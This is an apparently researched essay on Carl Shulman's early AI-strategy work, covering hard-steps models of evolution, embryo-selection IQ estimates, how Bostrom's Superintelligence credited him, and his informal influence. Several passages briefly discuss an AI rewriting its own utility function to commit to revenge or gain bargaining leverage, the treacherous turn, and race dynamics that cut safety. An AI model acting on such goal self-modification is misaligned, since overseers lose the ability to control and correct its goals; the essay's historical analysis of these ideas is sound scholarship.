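The timing of evolution provides separate evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that intelligence took a large part of the Earth's habitable lifetime to appear (about 4 billion years out of 5.5 billion, in the paper's figures). The typical time evolution needs to produce intelligence has no obvious connection to the lifetime of the Sun, so it could easily have been far shorter or far longer than 5.5 billion years. If it were far shorter, people should have appeared when the Earth was much younger. If it were far longer, intelligence would evolve on only a few planets, by luck, and could appear at any time while they were habitable. Carter concluded that the typical time is probably far longer, and that intelligence is very rare.

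Carter supposed that a few of the transitions on the way to intelligence were hard steps, whose expected waiting time is longer than a planet stays habitable. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he explained the idea with dice. Rolling two sixes in a row is easy in hundreds of throws but hard if there is time for only a few.

Hard steps all seem to take about the same time, even when some are much harder than others. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, imagined people trying to open five locks in a row by trial and error. On average, the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Everyone has only one hour, and you hear only about those who open all five. In one such success, the last three locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, although the fifth normally takes 100 times as long as the third. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take about 0.2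 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

This happens because a very hard lock is almost equally likely to open in any minute of the hour. Making it harder reduces the number of people who succeed but hardly changes when the successful ones open it. The time left after the last lock follows roughly the same pattern as the time spent on each hard lock. Finishing with 15 minutes to spare therefore suggests about three hard locks, which would divide the hour into four parts averaging about 15 minutes each.

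### How many hard steps

The same reasoning limits the number of hard steps on Earth. Suppose that each step has a tiny, constant chance of happening per year once the previous step is complete. The chance that one step happens within a time t is proportional to t. For two steps in sequence it is proportional to t², because doubling the time doubles the opportunities for each, and for n steps it is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that finish all n steps within a habitable period T, the share that finish by time t is therefore

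(t/T)ⁿ.

If the Earth has been habitable for 4.4 billion years and has 1.1 billion left, t/T is 4.4/5.5, or 0.8.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 14 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.00000002% |

The figure of 21 per cent for seven steps matches the one that Shulman and Bostrom took from Hanson. They headed this part of the paper with the claim that there were fewer than eight steps, but a one-in-five chance is weak support for that limit. By the usual 5 per cent standard, even 13 steps would be acceptable. Watson (2008) gave a best guess of four, which fits Carter's formula that n hard steps finish on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period, or 80 per cent for four steps.

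All these numbers depend on how long the Earth will stay habitable. Carter originally allowed only one or two hard steps because he expected life to last another 5 billion years. Later climate models reduced that to between 1 and 1.9 billion years. If 1.9 billion years remain, the figure for seven steps falls from 21 per cent to about 8 per cent.

The argument can rule out hundreds of hard steps much more reliably than it can distinguish five from ten. In the LessWrong discussion, someone asked why this should make intelligence seem easier to evolve. One of the paper's authors replied that people might have expected human intelligence to need hundreds or billions of hard innovations, for example in the design of the brain. Ruling out those possibilities makes easy evolution more probable, and it means that engineers trying to build an AI have fewer hard innovations to reproduce.

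But limiting the number of hard steps does not limit how hard each one is. A single step with odds of one in 10^1000 fits the timing as well as one with odds of one in ten. The paper acknowledges that, under SSA, the evidence is consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, so the case for easy evolution still depends on how likely one thought easy evolution was before considering the evidence.

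The abstract became more cautious before publication. The version quoted on LessWrong concluded that a probabilistic form of the evolutionary argument "emerges largely intact". The published abstract says that the objection can be wholly or moderately defused, depending on how disputed questions about selection effects are resolved. This was an improvement, because the earlier wording fits what follows from SIA much better than what follows from SSA.

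### At most one hard step since the chimpanzees

The timing model is more informative about recent evolution. People and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about 6 million years ago, which is 0.14 per cent of 4.4 billion years. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last of them has only just produced people. The other six could have happened at any time earlier in the history of life, so the chance that at least one of them happened in the last 6 million years is about 6 × 0.14 per cent, or 0.8 per cent.

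One hard step in this period is still quite possible, because observers always appear soon after the last step needed to produce them. If language was a hard step, people would live shortly after it on any planet where it happened. Carter's original list had just two hard steps, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) similarly pairs the genetic code with symbolic language.

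In his slides, Shulman extended the limit of one hard step to the whole period since the first primates, 55 to 85 million years ago. By the calculation above, the chance of a second hard step in that period is about 8 to 12 per cent, so this claim is less secure. He thought early hard steps mattered less for AI, since engineers have computers and don't need to invent multicellular life. He also noted that AI at the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee might give little warning of human-level AI.

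The timing model can miss some kinds of luck. In a footnote, Shulman and Bostrom consider planets where nervous systems evolve quickly but nearly always have a design that can't be extended to human-level intelligence. The poor design fills every niche and keeps better ones from evolving. The few planets that began with a good design would then reach intelligence on an ordinary schedule, so their timing wouldn't show how lucky they had been.

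Disasters also complicate Carter's model, because they can undo a step by killing every species that carries it. A LessWrong reader doubted that the model held up, given the extinction of the dinosaurs. Shulman and Bostrom had acknowledged that disasters would make the model underestimate the number of hard steps, but thought the effect would be small at plausible rates of disaster.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) argue in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* that if disasters keep destroying complex life, a planet produces intelligent life only if the fragile steps happen between disasters, so hard steps can come in clusters. If complex life suffers more than simple life, the steps also come faster toward the present, and the growth in complexity over the last 500 million years could include hard steps that earlier work missed.

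This weakens the limit of seven and the claim about primates more than it weakens the claim about chimpanzees. If such a disaster happened every 100 million years on average, two fragile steps would typically be tens of millions of years apart, and the chance of a gap under 6 million years would be only about 6 per cent.

### Perhaps there were no hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. Carter had found it hard to think of any reason why people should have arrived much later than evolution required. They reply that historians of the Earth can easily give one, because the air lacked enough oxygen for most of the planet's history. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's level of oxygen, and fires need about 88 per cent. The air has reliably contained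 that much for only about 400 million years, or the last 9 per cent of the planet's history. Complex cells and animals also had to wait for oxygen, although they needed far less. On this account, people arrived soon after the planet became fit for them.

Mills and colleagues also doubt that evolutionary steps which seem to have happened only once were improbable. The ancestors of plants became able to photosynthesise by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this was unique, but later found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same around 100 million years ago. Only three species of its kind are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know about them. In other cases the first species to succeed may have prevented later ones from establishing themselves, as humans may have done with other intelligent species.

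Hanson was not convinced. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, he argued that the major steps are spread roughly evenly through the Earth's history, and that the typical gap between them is about the same as the time life has left. He said this would be a remarkable coincidence if there were no hard steps. The average gap between the five most popular candidates, from the origin of life to modern humans, is 0.84 billion years, which does roughly match the time life has left.

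The even spacing is less impressive than it sounds, though. The hard-steps model predicts gaps that are equal on average but vary a lot. With five steps, the standard deviation should be around 0.8 billion years, but Mills and colleagues report 0.2 to 0.4 billion. The gaps are therefore somewhat more regular than the model predicts, possibly because researchers chose candidate steps partly for their even spacing.

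*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) cites Mills and colleagues' challenge to hard steps as having reduced the impact of "Grabby Aliens", Hanson's model of how civilisations spread through space. Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to hard steps but do not claim to have disproved them, and they accept that the rise of oxygen may itself have been unlikely.

Their argument mostly strengthens the 2012 conclusion about the difficulty of AI. Carter's reasoning was the main evidence from timing against the view that intelligence evolves easily, and a late supply of oxygen would explain the same delay. Late oxygen may also tighten the limit on the number of hard steps, an effect of built-in delays that Shulman and Bostrom noted. Suppose that some hard steps could not begin until the air reached modern oxygen levels 400 million years ago, and that 1.1 billion years remain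 in which to complete them. The chance of finishing n of them this early is (0.4/1.5)ⁿ, which is 27 per cent for one step, 7 per cent for two and 2 per cent for three. If the rise of oxygen was the step that required luck, civilisations would be rare but AI would be no harder to build, because engineers don't need to reproduce that step.

It does not address the possibility that our wormlike ancestors had a rare kind of brain. Telescopes may soon be able to tell whether old, Earth-like planets usually have oxygen in their air. That would be evidence about the origin of life and photosynthesis, but not about brains. Signs of technology on several such planets would be far better evidence, because humans could exist whether or not anyone else did.

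## What Superintelligence took from these papers, and how it credited them

The argument about repeating evolution probably reached far more readers through Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) than through the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, where he and Shulman had published their paper on it two years earlier. The book includes a box on what it would take to rerun evolution on a computer. It also discusses embryo selection, the advantages of a leading project, superorganisms and AI races, all of which Shulman had worked on. This overlap does not show that Bostrom took the ideas from Shulman, since the two were co-authors, discussed the book at length, and had read many of the same people.

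### Where Shulman's name appears

The bibliography of *Superintelligence* lists six works by Shulman. Two are journal articles he wrote with Bostrom, which also appear in Bostrom's *CV*, and two are the 2010 working papers, on AI drives and on superorganisms. The other two are *Which Consequentialism?* and a December 2012 talk on untrustworthy emulations. For comparison, the bibliography lists nine works by Yudkowsky alone and eleven by Hanson.

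It leaves out the 2009 paper on arms control, the 2011 abstract and the paper with Sandberg on software limits. It also leaves out "Racing to the Precipice", although Bostrom was one of its three authors.

At least six endnotes name Shulman. Four of them are in the last two chapters:

- Bostrom owes him a term, almost certainly "technology coupling", since the note falls where the book discusses how work on one technology can speed up another.
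- He thanks Shulman and Armstrong for help with the race model, and quotes the working paper on AI drives.
- He refers to the same working paper on how easily people's wants are satisfied.
- He is grateful to Shulman for emphasising that a good AI project would abandon a design after years of work if a different approach turned out to be a bit safer.

The index lists Shulman on two more pages of notes, one for chapter 2 and one for chapter 11. It omits the third note in the list, so there may be more such pages.

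In the acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks 60 people in alphabetical order for extensive discussions and 11 for especially detailed comments. Shulman is one of seven people on both lists, but he is not among the six whom Bostrom thanks for advice or research help with particular parts. Bostrom does not specify what any of these people contributed, and writes that "the influences are too many to fully document". The acknowledgements show that Shulman commented closely on the manuscript, but not that he had written about many of its subjects.

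### Ten passages compared

In the table, "cited" means the bibliography lists Shulman's work and a note, the index or the subject matter connects it to the passage. "Thanked only" means Bostrom names Shulman but does not cite the work containing the idea.

| Passage in the book | Related work by Shulman | Credit in the book | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating evolution (chapter 2) | Article with Bostrom, 2012 | Article in bibliography, Shulman in the chapter's notes | Cited |
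| Gains from embryo selection (chapter 2) | Article with Bostrom, 2014 | Article in bibliography | Cited |
| A decisive lead (chapter 5) | Arms control paper, 2009; abstract with Armstrong, 2011 | Neither in bibliography | No attribution found |
| The treacherous turn (chapter 8) | Paper with Yudkowsky and others, 2010 | Not in bibliography | No attribution found |
| Superorganisms (chapter 11) | Working paper, 2010 | Paper in bibliography, Shulman indexed in the main text | Cited |
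| Unification by treaty (chapter 11) | Same working paper | No index entry beyond the treaty section's first page | No attribution found |
| The race dynamic (chapter 14) | Report with Armstrong and Bostrom, 2013 | Thanks for help with the model | Thanked only |
| Wants that are easy to satisfy (chapter 14) | Working paper on AI drives, 2010 | Reference in a note | Cited |
| Hardware overhang (chapter 14) | Paper with Sandberg, 2010 | Not in bibliography | No attribution found |
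| Emulation before AI (chapter 14) | Talk with Salamon, 2011 | Thanks for one term | Thanked only |

The grade for treaties is the least certain, since the index may omit another short reference to a paper that is in the bibliography. The grades also do not measure how much Bostrom drew on Shulman's work. Bostrom might have reached an uncited idea independently, or relied heavily on a paper he cited only briefly.

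### A joint argument about evolution

Bostrom's discussion of evolution keeps the main conclusions of the 2012 article, as Katja Grace's summary of the chapter shows. One of these conclusions is that the existence of intelligent life on Earth does not show that evolution was likely to produce it.

That warning may well have been Bostrom's own contribution to the article, since he had published a book on observation selection effects in 2002. But Shulman's slides cover both the biology and the selection effects, so neither half can be clearly credited to one of them alone. Bostrom reused an argument that was partly his own and cited the article, as is normal in academic work.

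### Choosing among embryos

In the other joint article, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much parents using in vitro fertilisation could raise their child's expected IQ. The procedure often produces several embryos, so a clinic has to choose which to implant, and parents could ask for the one with the highest genetically predicted IQ.

IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points in the population, but embryos with the same parents vary less. Suppose that genetic differences whose effects simply add up account for half the variance in IQ, and that half of this genetic variance occurs between siblings. The standard deviation among embryos, counting only these differences, is then

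15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5 points.

The expected gain is 7.5 multiplied by the number of standard deviations by which the best of n random draws exceeds the average.

| Embryos to choose from | Best embryo, in standard deviations above average | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

Selecting from more embryos brings diminishing returns. Going from 2 embryos to 10 adds about 7 IQ points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds between 5 and 6.

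Repeated selection could achieve much more. If scientists could turn an embryo's stem cells into eggs and sperm, they could select an embryo, breed from it in the laboratory and select again, without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing one embryo in ten in each generation would add less than 65 IQ points after five generations and less than 130 after ten. They gave upper limits because the useful genetic variation gradually runs out.

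All these gains require a test that detects every relevant genetic difference. If a test explained only 2 per cent of the variance in IQ, the standard deviation of its predictions among sibling embryos would be 15 × √(0.02 × 0.5), or 1.5 points. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then gain about 2.3 IQ points instead of 11.5.

The effect on society also depends on how many parents use embryo selection. Shulman and Bostrom considered adoption by about 0.25 per cent, 10 per cent and more than 90 per cent of parents. If everyone gained 11.5 IQ points and the spread of scores stayed the same, about nine times as many people would score above 145. If only a tenth of the population gained that much, the number would almost double. Either change might speed up AI research or safety research, but only after the children had grown up.

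Bostrom's chapter on routes to superintelligence has a table of maximum IQ gains from embryo selection and another of its possible impacts in different scenarios. The article's two main tables cover the same subjects, and the book's bibliography lists the article. The two were published in the same year, so each may have drawn on the other. Someone who knows only the book could easily think the calculation was Bostrom's, but Shulman is the first author of the cited article.

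### Thanks for a model with three authors

The box on AI races in Bostrom's book follows the 2013 model closely. Bostrom's graphs show two teams and five teams with the same three levels of knowledge, and he too recommends having fewer competitors and giving them a larger stake in each other's success. He also describes a "risk ratchet", in which a team takes more risk to catch up and its rivals respond, until the risk is as high as it can be.

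The box overstates two results from the 2013 report. Bostrom writes that more competitors mean more risk in every scenario, and he calls the finding that information is bad in expectation "unequivocal". The report's formulas give exceptions to both claims. At full enmity, when teams know only their own capability, five teams are safer than two once the importance of capability passes about 7.3 (his graphs go up to 10). Teams are also sometimes safer when they know every team's capability than when they know only their own.

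Bostrom's note begins, "I am indebted to Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong for help with this model," which gives the impression that the model was his and that they assisted. But Shulman and Armstrong had promised such a model in a 2011 abstract that did not name Bostrom, and all three are credited on the 2013 report.

Timing may explain part of this. The last website visit Bostrom records was on 29 October 2013, and MIRI announced the report on 27 November, so he may have finished the note before there was a report to cite. But the bibliography lists two of his other joint papers as "forthcoming", and he could have listed this one the same way. Of the ten passages, this has the clearest gap in credit, because there is an earlier document with known authors and nearly the same content.

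Bostrom and Shulman kept collaborating, and Bostrom's website lists a later paper they wrote together on digital minds. This is weak evidence that Shulman did not feel wronged, since people have many reasons to keep working together.

### Papers that Shulman wrote alone

Bostrom did not co-write the two working papers of 2010, so any credit for them had to go to Shulman. The index lists pages 178–180 for both Shulman and superorganisms, which indicates that Bostrom names Shulman in the main text when discussing superorganisms. This is the most prominent credit Shulman receives in the book. Bostrom could easily have learned of the argument, because Shulman presented it in January 2010 at the Oxford Martin School, to which Bostrom belonged.

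Bostrom's next section is about forming a singleton by treaty, which Shulman's paper also covers. It is harder to judge how much this section owes to Shulman, because Bostrom had other material to work from. Shulman's distinctive proposal was to use emulations from every party as inspectors, but agreements to unite rival powers are a much older idea. Bostrom's bibliography includes a history of proposals for world federation and several economic studies of bargaining costs, a subject the index places in the same section.

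In his paper on AI drives, Shulman had suggested that an AI whose wants are easy to satisfy has little reason to risk a fight. This idea contributed to Bostrom's argument that rivals in an AI race should agree to share the gains, because most people's wants are also easy to satisfy in this sense. Bostrom notes that there is more than one uninhabited galaxy for every person alive, and that most people would prefer one galaxy for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. The expected number of galaxies is the same in both cases.

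Bostrom allows two exceptions. Some people care about being richer than everyone else, and no amount of resources can put them all first. Digital minds might also be able to turn extra wealth into extra years of life. Even then, he thinks most people would choose 2,000 more years for certain over a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, although the gamble averages 3,000. He cites Shulman with "Cf.", meaning "compare", and doesn't specify whether he drew on Shulman's work. That seems fair, since risk aversion is a standard idea in economics and Bostrom applies it to rival human projects, which Shulman did not.

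Bostrom also quotes this paper in his note on the race model, for Chalmers's anecdote about West Point. He therefore cites Shulman on arms races, but not the papers Shulman devoted to them.

### Ideas with several earlier sources

In chapter 5, Bostrom asks whether the leading project would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", and compares historical technology races. Shulman and Armstrong had used the dates of the first nuclear tests for much the same purpose. But Bostrom could have found these public dates elsewhere, and his bibliography includes two histories of nuclear weapons by Richard Rhodes, an army history of the Manhattan Project and economic studies of technology races. Bostrom had also published a paper on singletons in 2006, and in 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated the advantage of a leading AI project.

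A shared interest in the atomic bomb is weaker evidence of borrowing than an unusual example or a repeated mistake would be. Even so, Bostrom probably knew the 2011 abstract, because the model he helped write developed from it. So little had been published on AI arms races that a citation would have been useful to readers even if he took nothing from the abstract.

Credit for "hardware overhang" is also spread among several people. Yudkowsky had defined a resource overhang in the 2008 debate, before Shulman and Sandberg wrote their paper. Bostrom's index lists the same page of notes under both Sandberg and hardware overhang, so the note on hardware overhang may credit Sandberg, but the bibliography does not include the joint paper. Credit for the treacherous turn is shared too, since Shulman had described the danger only in joint papers.

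The passage on whether emulation should come before AI more specifically resembles the 2011 talk by Shulman and Salamon. They imagined giving emulated researchers four thousand subjective years to work on safety. Bostrom imagines a six-month lead and a 100,000-fold speed-up, which would give them fifty thousand years. Like Shulman and Salamon, he warns that research on emulation might produce brain-inspired AI instead. He calls this link between the technologies "technology coupling", a term he credits to Shulman.

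Bostrom adds a formula for the danger of going through two transitions, first to emulation and then to AI. If p₁ is the chance of catastrophe in the first and p₂ the chance in the second, given that the first goes well, the total risk is

p₁ + (1 − p₁) × p₂.

Suppose that going straight to AI carries a risk of 30 per cent, and that emulations would reduce this to 20 per cent. If the transition to emulation has a 15 per cent risk, the total is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.20, or 32 per cent, so going through emulation first is slightly worse. Salamon had thought emulation probably improved the odds. Bostrom, who may have used the talk as a starting point, finds the comparison very unclear, and favours emulation first only for someone quite pessimistic about people's ability to manage the transition to AI.

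### Three accounts of the book's origins

Arguments about the book's originality have mostly concerned Yudkowsky rather than Shulman. One dismissive description of it is "Eliezer with the serial numbers filed off and an Oxford logo added". The best evidence for this view is in chapter 4, on the speed of an intelligence explosion, where several terms and arguments resemble Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate. Goertzel (2015), in a review essay also called *Superintelligence*, discussed the book together with a collection of Yudkowsky's writings. The pairing suggests that readers saw Bostrom and Yudkowsky as part of one school, but it doesn't show who had an idea first.

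Bostrom used a good deal of Yudkowsky's work, but for the most part he credited it. The index of *Superintelligence* lists mentions of Yudkowsky in the main text of five chapters, including six consecutive pages on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The bibliography also includes one of his blog posts from the 2008 debate.

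On a rival account, Bostrom had some of the central ideas first. Yudkowsky had argued that it would be good to let a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom replied on the Extropians mailing list on 6 December 1998 that a system could be highly intelligent without any motivation to act morally. This is an early form of his later thesis that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

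Bostrom and Yudkowsky also discussed when a superintelligence should arrive. Bostrom wanted to weigh the 150,000 people who die each day against "the total number of sentiences that have died or may come to live". Yudkowsky thought that, after billions of years, the probability of success mattered more than a delay of a few hundred years. Both therefore saw that safety might be worth a long wait, an argument Bostrom developed in a 2003 paper on what is lost by delaying new technology.

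The exchange is good evidence against the claim that Bostrom learned everything from Yudkowsky, because it has a date and shows Bostrom correcting Yudkowsky on a central point. But it covers only two ideas and does not show that either man was the first to have them. It is also not evidence about superorganisms or AI races, which Shulman worked on more than ten years later.

On the third account, Bostrom organised ideas that many people already shared. He gives this some support when he writes that many of his ideas had "seep[ed] out" while he was working on the book and that many insights had come from outside. In a note to the first chapter, he traces the basic worry much further back. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is one they really want. Good was writing about the risks by 1970 and Marvin Minsky by 1984. Bostrom also finds a forerunner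 of his discussion of how to choose an AI's values in a paper Good published in 1982.

In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "a seminal contribution" to several areas of research. Another description calls the book "profoundly ambitious and original", but it is promotional and so is weak evidence. Brundage's judgement is compatible with all three accounts, because connecting scattered arguments that other people made first can be original work and can change a field.

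The third account fits the evidence best. It allows for Yudkowsky's large contribution and Bostrom's early messages, and it explains why the decisive lead and the treacherous turn are hard to trace to one person. It doesn't explain the missing citation of the race model well, because that model had a written report and three named authors.

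## Influence through comments, drafts and conversation

Shulman's comments on drafts, replies on blogs and conversations about problems are harder to trace than his reports, because they usually left nothing to cite. With a report, readers can check the citations and see, for example, that *Superintelligence* doesn't cite the 2013 race model. A few people have acknowledged his informal help in print, and Omohundro was the most specific.

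### Additions to "The Basic AI Drives"

Omohundro presented his argument about AI drives at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, a year before Shulman's first paper. According to the transcript published by Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, he told the audience that he had made a number of additions to the paper after comments from people in the room, "particularly Carl Schulman". (The transcript misspells the name.)

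Omohundro also credited Shulman with one of three exceptions to the rule that an AI normally protects its utility function from change. In this exception, which Omohundro called more interesting than the others and "due to Carl Schulman", an AI in a conflict gives itself a desire for revenge. He considered the other two unlikely: an AI whose goal is to have a different goal stored inside it, and an AI that deletes part of its utility function to save memory.

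Suppose a rival can steal resources worth 10 from an AI, and the AI can retaliate by losing another 5 itself to make the rival lose 30. After a theft, retaliating would only add to the AI's losses, so it won't retaliate, and a rival who knows this will steal. But if the AI first changes its goals so that it values punishing thieves at more than 5, it will retaliate. A rival who can see the change expects to lose 20 overall and leaves the AI alone, so the AI never has to retaliate. This doesn't work if the rival can't inspect the AI's goals. If the rival attacks by mistake, the AI ends up in a damaging fight that it would otherwise have avoided.

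Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) later devoted a paper to a broader version of this idea, arguing that an AI might change its utility function to get better at bargaining, promising, threatening and resisting blackmail, and that AIs in very competitive environments might converge on nearly the same utility function. James Miller, an economist, took part in the 2008 blog debate on brain emulations, so he could have heard the idea from Shulman. But game theorists have long known that being seen as vengeful can be an advantage, and an economist could easily have applied that to AI independently.

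The 2008 comment also resembles Bostrom's 2012 suggestion that an AI could adopt a goal of keeping its commitments. Bostrom cited Shulman's 2010 working paper there, rather than the comment.

### Thanks from Chalmers and from Oxford

In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers thanks six people for comments, including Shulman and Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute. Chalmers doesn't say what any of them contributed.

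Two passages in Chalmers's paper are close to Shulman's own work. In one, Chalmers says he thinks the biggest obstacle to AI is software rather than hardware, a possibility that Shulman and Sandberg explored in the same year. In the other, he notes that a critic could say evolution needed "an enormous amount of luck" to produce intelligence, an objection that Shulman and Bostrom examined at length in 2012. Shulman may have suggested one or both points, or he may have taken them up after reading Chalmers's draft. Chalmers describes the point about software as his own view. He also acknowledges that others, mostly outside universities, had discussed his main themes many times.

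The only citations between Chalmers and Shulman are in Shulman's papers. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong took their account of the intelligence explosion from Chalmers, and the article on evolution starts partly from Chalmers's argument.

A later example from Oxford is *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), in which Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn thank 37 people in alphabetical order, including Shulman, Armstrong and Hanson. They cite the race model when they warn that developers might abandon caution to be first.

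The next paragraph resembles Shulman's paper on superorganisms. Bostrom and colleagues warn that in a very competitive world economy, places that protect digital workers from mistreatment would be at a disadvantage. Shulman had argued in 2010 that a country that restricted what groups could do to their emulations would fall behind its rivals. The paragraph's only note cites a 2004 paper by Bostrom and a 2014 piece by Alexander. This is weak evidence that Shulman was owed credit, because he had built on Bostrom's earlier warnings about competition, and the idea that countries weaken their rules to compete is much older than either man's work.

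### Blog posts, comments and unfinished work

Shulman rarely blogged about AI in these years. Timelines lists 51 blog posts by him from 2009 to 2014, and none of their titles mentions AI. Most of the posts are about charity, careers, migration or animals. His public thinking on AI strategy is mainly in the short papers, a few talks, and comments on other people's posts, which the timeline doesn't list.

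Shulman's two posts on brain emulation from November 2008 are an exception. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues reprinted both under his name in their 2013 e-book, so later authors can cite them as book chapters. In the comments at the time, Shulman also suggested that a government could copy people it trusted and regularly replace the copies. That idea is easy to trace too, because he developed it in the 2010 paper, which Bostrom cited.

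The ideas in Shulman's LessWrong comments from October 2011 are harder to assign to one person, because he drew on Hanson and Bostrom, and someone who first met their ideas there could easily credit him with them. A reader called his fear of unrestrained competition paranoid and thought that advanced civilisations would be more likely to trade. Shulman referred the reader to "burning the cosmic commons", Hanson's argument that colonists racing through space might use up whatever they find in order to go faster. He also told the reader that a powerful enough monopolies commission would be a singleton, which is Bostrom's term.

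Blog posts can also show an author changing his mind. In September 2012 Shulman published one called "Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading". If the title is right, colonists who care about happiness would expand only slightly more slowly than colonists who care only about expansion. Competition in space would then be much less likely to eliminate everything of value, a danger raised in the 2010 paper. Someone who read only his papers would probably think he was as worried as before.

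The profile on the EA Forum credits Shulman with originating three ideas that are not about AI strategy: iterated embryo selection (the repeated selection described in his article with Bostrom), hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible) and donor lotteries. In a donor lottery, 100 people might each put in $1,000, and one of them, chosen at random, decides where the whole $100,000 goes, so only the winner has to spend weeks comparing charities. Timelines lists a post from January 2014 suggesting that small donors who envy the opportunities of big ones "can go to Las Vegas", and another from March 2016 on setting up such a lottery. The 2014 post is good evidence that he had the basic idea by then, but not that he was the first to have it.

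Shulman never published some of his other work, even on a blog. He reportedly has "a giant folder of hundreds of blog post drafts". A 2011 list on LessWrong, which Timelines later used, includes two papers as forthcoming. One, written with Bostrom, came out the next year as the article on evolution. The other, "Arms Races and Intelligence Explosions", written with Armstrong, seems never to have appeared in full, though its planned model became the 2013 report. Anyone who used its other arguments therefore had only the abstract to cite.

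Timelines also mentions a talk on risk-averse preferences as a safety technique for AI, which its compilers had not yet added to the main list. Later proposals for risk-averse AIs recommend roughly what the talk's title describes. Those proposals could have come from the talk, from Shulman's 2010 paper on AI drives, or directly from the economics of risk.

In August 2013, Shulman discussed the indirect, long-term effects of charity with Holden Karnofsky, Rob Wiblin, Paul Christiano and Nick Beckstead. The transcript runs to about 13,000 words, longer than any of his papers from the period. The next month, GiveWell interviewed him about global catastrophic and existential risks. Karnofsky, who had been unimpressed by the Singularity Institute in 2011, later led Open Philanthropy, which became a major funder of AI safety research. Advice to a funder can affect which research gets done without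 appearing in the resulting papers. The interview is evidence that GiveWell wanted Shulman's opinion, but it doesn't establish whether GiveWell acted on it.

### The complaint that Hanson ignored him

The only public dispute over credit for Shulman's work in these years seems to have been small. By June 2011 a LessWrong user had complained in *[link] Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* about Robin Hanson's recent posts on the economics of emulation. The user was "mystified" that Hanson had neither linked to Shulman's 2010 paper nor commented on it, because the user thought it contained many of the same ideas and took them further. The user had been about to complain again on Hanson's blog, but then noticed that nobody had posted the paper on LessWrong either.

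This suggests that few people read the paper, even among those who knew the author and were interested in the subject. Hanson may not have read it, or may not have thought it worth a post.

Hanson also had little reason to cite Shulman's paper for the economics, which he had published himself in 1994. Shulman cites work by Hanson and others, including on the risk that copies of an emulation will change their values as their experiences diverge. The complaint would have been much stronger if Hanson's posts had relied on what Shulman added, such as the use of deletion to keep groups loyal, but the user didn't point to any passage that did.

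One reader of the complaint praised the paper and thought that its conclusions needed no deep insight or hard-to-find information, and were what anyone would conclude after thinking seriously about emulations. The reader admitted to exaggerating, but if this is even partly true, other people could have reached the same conclusions without reading Shulman, which weakens any claim of borrowing.

Hanson responded to the complaint in October 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*, which opens by noting that some people thought he should have commented already. He quoted Shulman's paper at length and gave detailed objections to it. He also remarked that the paper was undated, which makes it harder to tell who wrote what first.

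A year later, Hanson invited Shulman to write for his blog. According to Timelines, Hanson wanted more time to write a book, and Shulman, Wiblin and Katja Grace joined as co-bloggers. The book was probably his next one, *The Age of Em*, which describes loyal clans of copies and workers who last a day. The invitation suggests there was little ill feeling between Hanson and Shulman. It also means they were in regular contact while Hanson worked on the book, so ideas could have passed in either direction.

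### What other people say about him

Several people have described Shulman as influential, but some knew his work much better than others. Wiblin, who blogged alongside Shulman from 2012 and took part in the 2013 conversation, probably knew the most about his early work. He called Shulman's concrete visions of how superhuman AI might develop "highly influential" when introducing a much later interview for 80,000 Hours. He didn't say whom those visions had influenced, and hosts tend to praise their guests.

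The interview and the early papers share some topics. Shulman and Wiblin discuss how hard it would be to prevent coups once AI runs the army and police, and which treaties might help. Shulman also argues that AIs could be more transparent than people, which would let countries prove to one another how an AI works. In 2009 and 2010, he had already suggested using machines as treaty inspectors. A policy adviser who got the idea from the podcast would probably cite the podcast, if they cited anything.

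In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Dwarkesh Patel describes the second half of his seven-hour 2023 interview with Shulman as the episode that had the biggest impact on his worldview. This is strong evidence of the interview's effect on Patel, but it doesn't show what researchers learned from Shulman ten years earlier.

In the same interview, Shulman says that companies within months of each other face a worse dilemma than companies further apart, because each knows that a rival will take the risk if it doesn't. Similarly, he says that a country a year or two ahead can hold off on building a dangerous robot army, but may go ahead when its rivals get close. This closely resembles the main result of the 2013 race model, in which a small lead forces the leader to cut safety. Patel's listeners heard the conclusion without the model, and might not know that the model exists.

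A researcher who entered AI safety between about 2015 and 2020 has also listed Shulman as one of the field's eleven founders, along with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson. The list covers people who set up the field's early institutions and ideas before about 2015, so it at least roughly matches the period of Shulman's early papers. But the researcher joined the field later and admits to relying on gossip and other unreliable sources.

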